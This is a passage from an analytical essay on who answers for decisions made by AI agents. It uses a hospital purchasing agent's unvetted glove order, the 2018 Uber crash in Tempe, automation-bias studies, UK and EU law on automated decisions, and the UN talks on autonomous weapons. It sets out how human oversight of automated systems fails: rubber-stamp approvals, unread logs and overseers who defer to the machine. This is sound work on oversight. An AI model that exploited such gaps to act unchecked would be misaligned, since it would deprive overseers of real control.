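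| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while working | The provider | The agent orders from an unapproved supplier despite the rule |
| Inspection | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | The principal, or the provider if the records are unreadable | The log goes unread |

In the glove order, the hospital failed at both specification and inspection. The company's software followed its settings, though Baum and colleagues leave open whether providers share the duty of oversight through the defaults they supply.

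When both sides have failed, they consider each *fully* answerable. One party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. Kiener accordingly argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. The patient could demand an answer from both the hospital and the company, and the remaining problem would be the practical one of whom to ask first. That could be quite serious if each kept referring her to the other.

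A larger difficulty is that the theory covers a single person who supervises her own agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover several principals who share oversight, or an institutional principal. The hospital is an institution, and its procurement office and supply manager shared oversight without agreeing who did what. Knowing that the principal must answer is not enough to determine which of them should have written the rule or read the log.

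### Luck and the appearance of control

Written agendas and inspection records could make people look in control when they are not. The supply manager might sign the log every Friday without reading it, and an auditor would find the paperwork in order. Baum and colleagues reply that their demands make such pretence easier to detect, because an agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a checklist, and real inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The principal also remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork. They admit that none of this prevents the pretence. If reading the records sometimes leads someone to change the rules, that might be a useful sign that the inspection is real.

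Their other main objection concerns moral luck, in which a person's moral standing can seem to depend on events she did not control. Suppose two hospitals leave the same rule out of their instructions, but only one has a supplier that runs late. The theory may seem to turn that hospital's bad luck into a fault, by treating an agenda that happened not to cover the delay as an inadequate agenda.

Baum and colleagues answer that strict answerability does not depend on how things turn out. Luck may affect whether a principal has a good justification or excuse, but failing to anticipate something is a fault only if she could reasonably have anticipated it. By that standard, the two hospitals were equally careless. In practice, only one has a patient asking for an explanation. Inspectors who looked for missing rules before anything went wrong would reduce this difference, since they would ask the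 lucky hospital the same questions.

### Supervisors and control gaps

Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should not think of self-driving cars and military robots as acting on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. He describes the machines' activity as part of a collaboration in which humans have authority, which he thinks leaves much less room for responsibility gaps. This description fits the research leader who reads her agent's records and corrects it. It is less helpful for the glove order, because nobody was supervising small purchases. Even if the procurement office managed the agent by choosing its settings, we still need to know who *should* have been supervising it.

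*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) starts from risk. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap, and the danger he poses to others is unacceptable. A sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes may have none, however terrible the result. A machine that cannot understand moral reasons may still have no control gap if it imitates that understanding well enough to make its risks acceptable.

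Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people have a duty to prevent or close control gaps. For machines, the duty falls on "enablers", including designers, manufacturers and regulators. They can give people meaningful control, engineer the machine to be safer, use social control or, in principle, make the machine a moral agent. If they neglect the duty, they are indirectly to blame for the harm that follows, much as someone who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash. By this standard, the purchasing agent had a control gap because it could buy surgical supplies from anyone, a risk that was unacceptable under the hospital's own rule. The procurement office enabled this by its choice of settings, and the software company perhaps by its choice of default.

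They also think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So blame cannot be fitting when there is no one to blame. This does not refute the weaker claim that blame *seems* fitting in such cases. They explain that impression by saying that people overlook excuses, forget about indirect blame, and compare machines with human adults. They think a young child, who deserves no blame, is a better comparison. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes the milder proposal of replacing the concept with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

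Starting from risk requires deciding which risks are acceptable, which is difficult. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we may tolerate less from machines than from people, because some flaws are part of being human. But a hospital and its patients could disagree about how many torn gloves are acceptable, and the definition of a control gap cannot settle that disagreement.

### Becoming responsible by declaring it

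Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a high-ranking commander could fill any gap in responsibility by accepting "blank check" responsibility for everything that autonomous weapons under her command might do. As a condition of holding her post, she would agree in advance to take the blame and the punishment. They compare this with a patient consenting to the known risks of a treatment, and with the duties people take on when they accept a job.

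Kiener objected in 2022 that whether the commander deserves blame depends on whether she is at fault, not on what she has declared. If she is not at fault, her declaration cannot make blame appropriate, just as nobody becomes worthy of hatred by announcing that he is. The same objection applies to punishment, because punishment expresses blame.

Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault. But it mostly does so for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing people who have surrendered. Consent might make such punishment fairer if the commander had a real choice each time, but then she could refuse, and the responsibility gap would remain. If she must instead accept responsibility for all future harms when she takes the post, she cannot know the extent of what she is agreeing to.

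Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable by declaring it, either beforehand or after the harm. He compares this with consent, where a person gives permission simply by communicating that she is giving it. A hospital director who had never heard of the agent could tell the patient, "I will answer for this." She would then owe the patient an explanation, and the patient could complain if the director gave none. This seems right, since promises also create duties. But her declaration would not make her blameworthy for the order or make the procurement office any less blameworthy.

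If Baum and colleagues are right that roles already make people strictly answerable, the director may have owed that explanation even without her declaration. The declaration would matter more where roles are unclear, as they were between the procurement office and the supply manager, or where a harm falls outside everyone's role. The patient would also know from it whom to ask.

A declaration of responsibility is worth little if the person who makes it cannot explain what the agent did. Suppose the hospital asked the supply manager to sign a form accepting responsibility for all the agent's purchases, without letting her change its settings or giving her time to read its log. She could not explain why the agent was free to use any supplier, because other people made that choice, and the form would mostly protect them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper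 by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, criticises "solutionism", the belief that a new legal or technical tool can solve the problem by itself. For the supply manager's signature to mean something, the hospital would have to give her the authority to change the settings, the records she needs to explain a purchase, and the right to refuse the job.

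## What it takes for a human to take control of a decision

Suppose the gloves had cost 12,000 euros, enough to trigger the hospital's approval gate. A purchasing manager would have seen the order on her screen with two buttons, "approve" and "reject". If she had clicked "approve" two seconds later, the hospital's records would show that a human made the decision, but she probably would not have decided anything about the supplier.

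A takeover is the transfer of a decision from an automated system to a human. The manager was present and clicked to send the order, but a takeover requires more than that.

### Five conditions

A person can take over a decision only if she has the authority to change the outcome, the relevant information, enough time, the competence to use the information, and a real alternative.

A manager has authority over an AI agent's order if her rejection stops it and her boss won't routinely overrule her. If the agent could place the order anyway, she would only be commenting on it.

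The information a person sees has to be relevant to the decision. A screen that lists the price, the delivery date and forty lines of specification doesn't help much if it leaves out that the hospital has never bought from this supplier.

Whether she has enough time depends on her whole workload. If a proper check takes four minutes and the agent sends her 150 orders a day, checking them all would take ten hours, so she could check any one order but not all of them in a normal workday.

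Competence means knowing what to do with the facts. A manager who sees the words "new supplier" but doesn't know the vetting rule won't stop the order, and neither will one who can't tell a proper test certificate from a worthless one.

Finally, she needs an acceptable alternative to approving the order. If the only alternative is to cancel operations when the gloves run out, she may reasonably feel that she has no choice. She would have a choice if she could buy from a more expensive approved supplier or borrow gloves from another hospital.

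If she meets all five conditions, she can take control of the decision, but she does so only if she considers the order and lets her conclusion determine which button she clicks. One useful test is whether she would have rejected the order if the screen had given her a good reason to. This is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking test, applied to her click.

### Three ways to click "approve"

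Suppose the manager's screen shows that the supplier is new and lists an approved supplier who charges more. She knows the vetting rule. The table compares three versions of her approval.

| | After two seconds | After reading the order | After reading false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information | Available but unread | Yes | No |
| Time | Depends on her workload | Yes | Yes |
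| Competence | Unused | Yes | Yes, but it doesn't help |
| Real alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes, but she sees no reason to take it |
| Has she taken over the choice of supplier? | No | Yes | No |

She approved the order after two seconds and would have approved almost anything, so the agent chose the supplier. She is to blame for not using her control if she had time to check the order, but if she had 149 others to check, much of the blame belongs to whoever gave her that workload. A quick approval can still be a real decision. An experienced buyer can recognise a routine order at a glance, or may have decided last month to accept anything from a supplier she trusts, but neither applies to a supplier she has never heard of.

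In the second version, she sees that nobody has vetted the supplier, weighs that against the six days of stock, and approves. She has taken control of the decision even though she agreed with the agent, and it is hers even if the gloves turn out to be bad.

In the third version, a software fault has wrongly marked the supplier as approved. The manager reads everything carefully and clicks. She has decided to buy from a vetted supplier, but the hospital then buys from an unvetted one. Unless she should have noticed the fault, she does not meet the knowledge condition for blame, and her careful reading gave her no more control over the risk to patients than the two-second click did.

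### When a later choice displaces an earlier one

If the manager did take over the decision, the people who acted before her may seem to be no longer responsible. In *Causation in the Law*, a study of how lawyers and ordinary people identify causes, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. The idea is that people don't cause each other's choices in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. This principle also explains why we often trace an event back to a deliberate act and no further. If a roof collapses because a neighbour secretly weakened its beams, we call the neighbour the cause, not the weak beams.

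The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, relied on the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). It held that someone who helps to supply an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if the recipient, a fully informed and responsible adult, freely takes it and dies.

Of the three approvals, only the one given after a proper reading could be an act of this kind. The two-second click was not a deliberate choice of supplier, and the approval based on false data was not an informed one. In those two cases, the earlier choices of the software company and the procurement office are still causes of the purchase in the full sense.

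Even the manager's careful approval fits the principle poorly. She is doing the job the hospital gave her with a product the company built for that job, which looks a lot like acting in concert with them rather than exploiting a situation they created. She also puts patients at risk, whereas the drug user in *Kennedy* risked his own life.

Some precautions exist because other people make bad choices. A decorator who promises to lock the house and then leaves it open can't excuse himself by saying that the thief acted freely. Similarly, if the supplier restriction exists because hurried buyers skip vetting, the office that left it off isn't excused when a hurried buyer skips vetting. Her approval makes her responsible too, but it doesn't necessarily relieve anyone else of responsibility.

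Some legal theorists, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, object to making responsibility depend entirely on whether the second act was free, deliberate and informed. The objection has some force here because a machine can influence an approver without deceiving or compelling her. An order marked "recommended", with a timer counting down to the delivery deadline, puts more pressure on a manager than a plain list of suppliers. She may be free in both cases, but the designer of the first screen had more influence on her choice.

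### Deciding by doing nothing

In the original case, nobody approved the order. The supply manager never opened the log, so she made no decision about the order. If she had opened the log, seen that the supplier was unvetted and let the order stand because she needed the gloves, that would have been as much a decision as clicking "approve".

Even if reading the log was her duty, neglecting it was not a free, deliberate and informed choice of the outcome, so it didn't displace what others had done earlier. Responsibility for failing to take control is different from responsibility for taking control and deciding badly.

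At level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system acts unless a person vetoes its proposal within a time limit. Silence leaves the same record whether the person studied the proposal and accepted it or never saw it. A hospital that wants to treat silence as a decision therefore needs some evidence that the person knew what she was allowing.

### Controlling the action but not the plan

Even the manager who reads the order carefully takes control of less than the record suggests. She controls one action, sending this order, but the agent had already chosen the plan, which was to cover the whole three-week delay with one large purchase from a new supplier. It could instead have bought a week's supply from an approved supplier and waited for news. If she clicks "reject", the plan stays in place, and an hour later the agent may send her an order to another unknown supplier.

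To take control of the agent's plan, the buyer would need to see the alternative plans and be able to impose one of them. She could approve every action and still have no control over the plan. Similarly, to take control of the options, she would need to see suppliers outside the agent's shortlist and be able to choose one of them. If every supplier on the shortlist is unvetted, any gloves she buys from it will be unvetted, however carefully she chooses.

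Conversely, the hospital can control the plan through rules set in advance, such as the supplier restriction, without anyone looking at individual orders. So a record of human approval should also state what the approver was able to change.

### How well people take over

Driving experiments show how long it takes a person to resume control of a machine. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over from the automation when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they took longer when they had been doing something else. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to steer steadily. Taking the wheel is therefore only the first step in regaining control. A purchasing manager who takes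 over a decision from an AI agent is under less time pressure, but she also needs time to understand the situation before she can decide well.

A supervisor may also stop paying attention, which psychologists call automation complacency. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), researchers have found it in industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aircraft crashes. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so supervisors watch a machine less closely when it is more reliable. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States and wrote the report, concluded from this research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for its failures.

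People who do pay attention may still defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that usually pointed out important events. When the computer failed to point out an event, those students responded only 59% of the time, although their other instruments showed the event correctly. Students without the computer responded to 97% of the same events.

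Competence only partly protects people from following a wrong suggestion. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed the mammograms correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% and 46% of the time. The radiologists had authority, years of training and the image in front of them, but they still often followed the wrong suggestion.

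There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, and varied how much they took part in planning and in carrying out the plan. People readily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible, so just showing the purchasing manager a plan may not give her control over it. Anthropic's records are somewhat more encouraging, because experienced Claude Code users stepped in more often than beginners. But those users had chosen to use the agent and could see its work on code they cared about, which is quite different from clearing a queue of other departments' orders.

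Approvers do sometimes have control. The most experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion nearly half the time. But an organisation can't establish that a person had control by listing her powers and qualifications. A direct test would be to put some deliberately bad orders in the manager's queue and count how many she rejects. If she approves 19 out of 20, the approval gate provides little protection. Such a test might also keep her more alert, because bad orders would no longer be rare.

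### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the automated system and to take over in an emergency, which she could do at any moment by braking or steering. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

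| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane | Was looking down as the car came out of a curve |
| About 2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the next lane | Was looking down at the last moment when full braking would have stopped the car in time |
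| 1.2 | Recognised the danger and began to hold back its braking | Was looking down |
| About 1 | Was still holding back its braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design took no account of people who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. When it finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause to avoid violent braking at false alarms, and the system did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only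 if that could prevent the collision altogether. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, Uber relied on the driver.

Vasquez appeared to meet all five conditions, but she looked up too late. She had the authority to brake and a clear view of the road. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians crossing in the wrong place, and had driven this route 73 times with the system on. Braking was a real alternative. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez had about one second left when she looked up.

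So she could have taken control but did not. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Like a drunk driver, she lacked control at the time of the crash because of what she had done earlier.

But the two to four seconds apply only to a driver who is already watching, and Uber had made it harder to keep watching for hours. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second employee, who recorded unusual events, from its test cars and given that task to the driver. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the videos, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had checked those of the driver in the crash. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to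 switch off whenever the automated system was on, because the two interfered with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking active, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and neglect of automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It described the driver's distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. Both can be true, since an employer can foresee that some people will deliberately stop watching a machine that hardly ever fails. By Hart and Honoré's principle, her inattention did not displace Uber's choices as causes of the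 crash, because although she chose to look away, she did not know Herzberg was there and never chose to let the car keep going.

### Where the blame went

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's only job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers replied that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television programme played on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts or weighed her responsibility against Uber's.

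The Tempe crash seems to fit the concept of a moral crumple zone very well. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the concept with the crash as its opening example. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator who had limited control absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system.

Elish's first detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.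 Yet the operators, like the purchasing manager with false data, had authority over the decision without knowing the fact they needed, which was the actual water level. The managers, who had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, had more control over the risk than the news coverage suggested.

Tempe fits the concept less well. Vasquez had a clear view and a working brake pedal, so she was not merely a scapegoat with little control. Blaming her also did not fully protect the system. The NTSB criticised Uber at length, Arizona's governor stopped its tests, and Uber later put a second person back in its cars and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

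Elish's idea does describe how unevenly the consequences fell. Vasquez, the person nearest the crash, bore all the criminal liability. Nobody was charged for removing her colleague, leaving the videos unwatched, or giving the system a second in which it would neither brake nor warn her. The people who did these things had less immediate control than she did, but they had months to use it, while she had at most four seconds. We can accept that Vasquez deserved blame and still think it was wrong that blaming her made it easier to stop examining what people higher up had done, which is the problem Elish's concept identifies.

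The hospital's own responsibility also depends on which kind of approver it has created. A manager with a quiet afternoon, a clear screen and an approved supplier to fall back on is not a moral crumple zone, and she deserves much of the blame for the gloves if she approves the order after two seconds. A manager with 150 orders a day and a screen that doesn't show which suppliers have been vetted comes very close to being one, because the hospital has asked her to approve orders while giving her little chance to judge them.

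## How the law marks who took a decision

Legislators and courts have drawn the line between a machine's decision and a human's in different places. In Britain, a driver will again become responsible for a self-driving car when a warning period ends. In the European Union, a bank employee might sign a loan refusal that the law treats as a computer's decision. These rules determine who is responsible for a decision or which safeguards apply to it, while other rules determine who pays compensation.

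### Driving and the end of a countdown

The important boundary on the SAE scale is between level 2, where the driver has to supervise the car constantly, and level 3, where she only has to be ready to take over when the car alerts her. A driver who reads a book is neglecting her job at level 2 but may be doing nothing wrong at level 3.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes much the same distinction without using the levels. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs constant monitoring, like the Uber test car in Tempe, would not qualify as self-driving.

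Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), creates a new legal role, the user-in-charge. This person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. She commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, an overview by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives, and a public register must name that entity.

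When she needs to take over the driving, the car issues a transition demand, which gives her a set period to take control. Her immunity lasts until that period ends. It then normally lapses whether or not she has taken control, so someone who sleeps through the demand can be liable as the driver even though no human is driving. She keeps the immunity only if the offence results from the car's failure to meet the requirements for handling a user who doesn't respond.

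The Act also covers the moments just after a person takes over. Suppose the car drifts out of its lane, the woman in the driving seat grabs the wheel, and the car hits a parked van a second later. She is immune if the collision results from what the car did, unless it also results from her driving less well than could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. A court could read "in the circumstances" as allowing for the time drivers need to steer steadily again.

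The user-in-charge keeps some duties when the car drives itself. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she still cannot be drunk or unlicensed. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it there. If she tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions, she loses the immunity altogether. She commits an offence if she switches the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies. This last duty resembles the check that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect of a pilot before take-off, because it applies to the decision to hand over control.

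A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, usually, that the transition period hadn't ended. Because a few seconds could decide a criminal case, the car's records are very important.

Drivers probably cannot rely on these rules yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but the section that defines the user-in-charge did not take effect then, and the government says it aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

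A similar rule for purchasing would clear the hospital's supply manager of responsibility for the 8,000-euro glove order. She was in a position to cancel it, as a user-in-charge is to steer, but the system only recorded the order in a log, which is not a transition demand because it didn't require her to act.

### Decisions about people and how much the human added

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human look at their case and can contest the outcome.

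Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks to approve it at the end. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which is close to the conditions for a takeover.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain its data about her, it outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions.

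The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion therefore depends on a finding of fact about what banks did with the scores. A person subject to an automated decision also has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court worried that people might be unable to use this right if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank might not know the logic and SCHUFA, which did, would not have to explain it.

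SCHUFA therefore treats the output a person relies on, rather than her signature, as the decision. This fits cases in which her signature is a formality, but how often people follow a machine is imperfect evidence of who decided. A loan officer might examine every application for an hour and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because those applicants cannot repay. To tell her from a colleague who looks only at the number, we would need to know what each does when the score is plainly wrong. The judgment does not make every score a decision, and *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, stresses how much it depended on the weight the score carried.

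In the UK, the statute itself addresses the quality of human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with provisions that have applied since February 2026. Under them, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

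The 2025 Act is also looser than the EU rule in that it generally permits fully automated decisions, as long as the person affected is told about them and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The strict limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British company has less reason to pretend that a human made a decision, because full automation no longer usually makes the decision unlawful.

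EU law may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. It keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the question in SCHUFA would remain.

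Neither the EU rule nor the British one covers an order for gloves, because the order is not a decision about a person. They would come closer to applying if the agent used an automated rating to drop a glove maker who trades under her own name and depends on the hospital for her income.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for recruiting staff, assessing credit and controlling certain safety equipment. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

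- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

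These requirements concern what the overseer is *able* to do. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with a clear screen and a working stop button, and the overseer could then approve everything without looking. The article does not settle whether the resulting decision is hers. Article 14 also covers awareness of over-reliance, but awareness alone may not help much, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had years of training. The article is better understood as a duty to make control possible, which a court or regulator can check before anything goes wrong.

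The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. These duties would probably never apply to the hospital's agent, because buying supplies is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### Weapons and judgement exercised in advance

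The problem is hardest with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone's approval once a person has activated them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each strike. American officials told UN talks in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, and that a person can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon. A commander may do so by deciding where, when and why to use it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has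 consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" in an international text.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Their *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By early September, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft also listed what this involved:

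- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the terms of the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

Most of these measures take effect before the weapon chooses anything. They are comparable to the hospital's 10,000-euro limit and its unused supplier restriction.

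The final report was weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but drops references to ethics and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The campaign group blames Russia and the United States, among others. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also reports that the United States wanted flexibility about human judgement.

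The order of the words changed as well. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, appears to show the experts' chair describing a requirement of "control and human judgment". Turkey's delegate used the same phrase shortly before the report's adoption. Human Rights Watch had urged states to put "human" before each noun. With the new order, a state could argue that only the judgement has to be human.

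According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that it did not think the words required constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia also supports human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. States that agree on the words may therefore permit different weapons.

The experts' chair recorded that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation, they have selected the targets themselves, but if they specify only a category, such as military radars, and the system finds the individual radars to attack, the system has selected the targets. Closed and open delegation differ in much the same way. An order to buy gloves from either of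 two named suppliers leaves the agent less to decide than an order to buy from anyone whose gloves meet the specification.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes narrowing that selection by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and become protected again before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank's status is much less likely to change. People who decide in advance need the facts they rely on to stay true until the weapon acts, and the restriction would make that more likely.

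The treaty's review conference in November 2026 left most of this unsettled. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference works by consensus, so any of the three opponents could block binding rules. The general law of war still applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

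### The purchasing manager under each rule

Each of these rules contains a test we can apply to the manager who approved the 12,000-euro glove order, though none governs the order. The table compares her two-second click with an approval after a proper reading.

| Rule | What the line turns on | Two-second click | Approval after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act | A moment, the end of the transition period | Her decision, and a careless one | Her decision |
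| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | How strongly the human draws on the output | The agent's decision, if she approves nearly everything | Her decision, if she would have rejected a bad order |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement is meaningful | The agent's decision | Her decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether she is able to oversee the system | No answer about who decided | No answer about who decided |
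| US Directive 3000.09 | Whether people can exercise appropriate judgement, perhaps in advance | Depends mostly on earlier choices | Depends partly on earlier choices |
| UN experts' report of 2026 | Control and human judgement, partly through limits set in advance | The same | The same |

Only the driving rule depends mainly on timing, which is a great advantage because a court can establish when a countdown ended more easily than what someone was thinking. But if we applied that rule to approvals, the hospital could make the manager responsible for any order by putting it on her screen. Under the data protection rules, a decision approved with a rushed click still counts as the machine's, so the hospital would gain nothing by having someone hurriedly approve it. However, investigators would have to find out how the manager worked, and the hospital could try to mislead them by making her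 wait thirty seconds before the "approve" button appeared.

The rules also differ when she approves an order that the software wrongly marked as coming from an approved supplier. By the logic of the driving rule, she would stay protected if the error arose before she took over and she behaved as a careful buyer would. Under SCHUFA, if buyers almost always accept a supplier marked "approved", producing that mark may be the real decision, and whoever runs the software should have to explain it. The British test is harder to apply, because she thought carefully about the order but had no way of discovering that the supplier was not approved.

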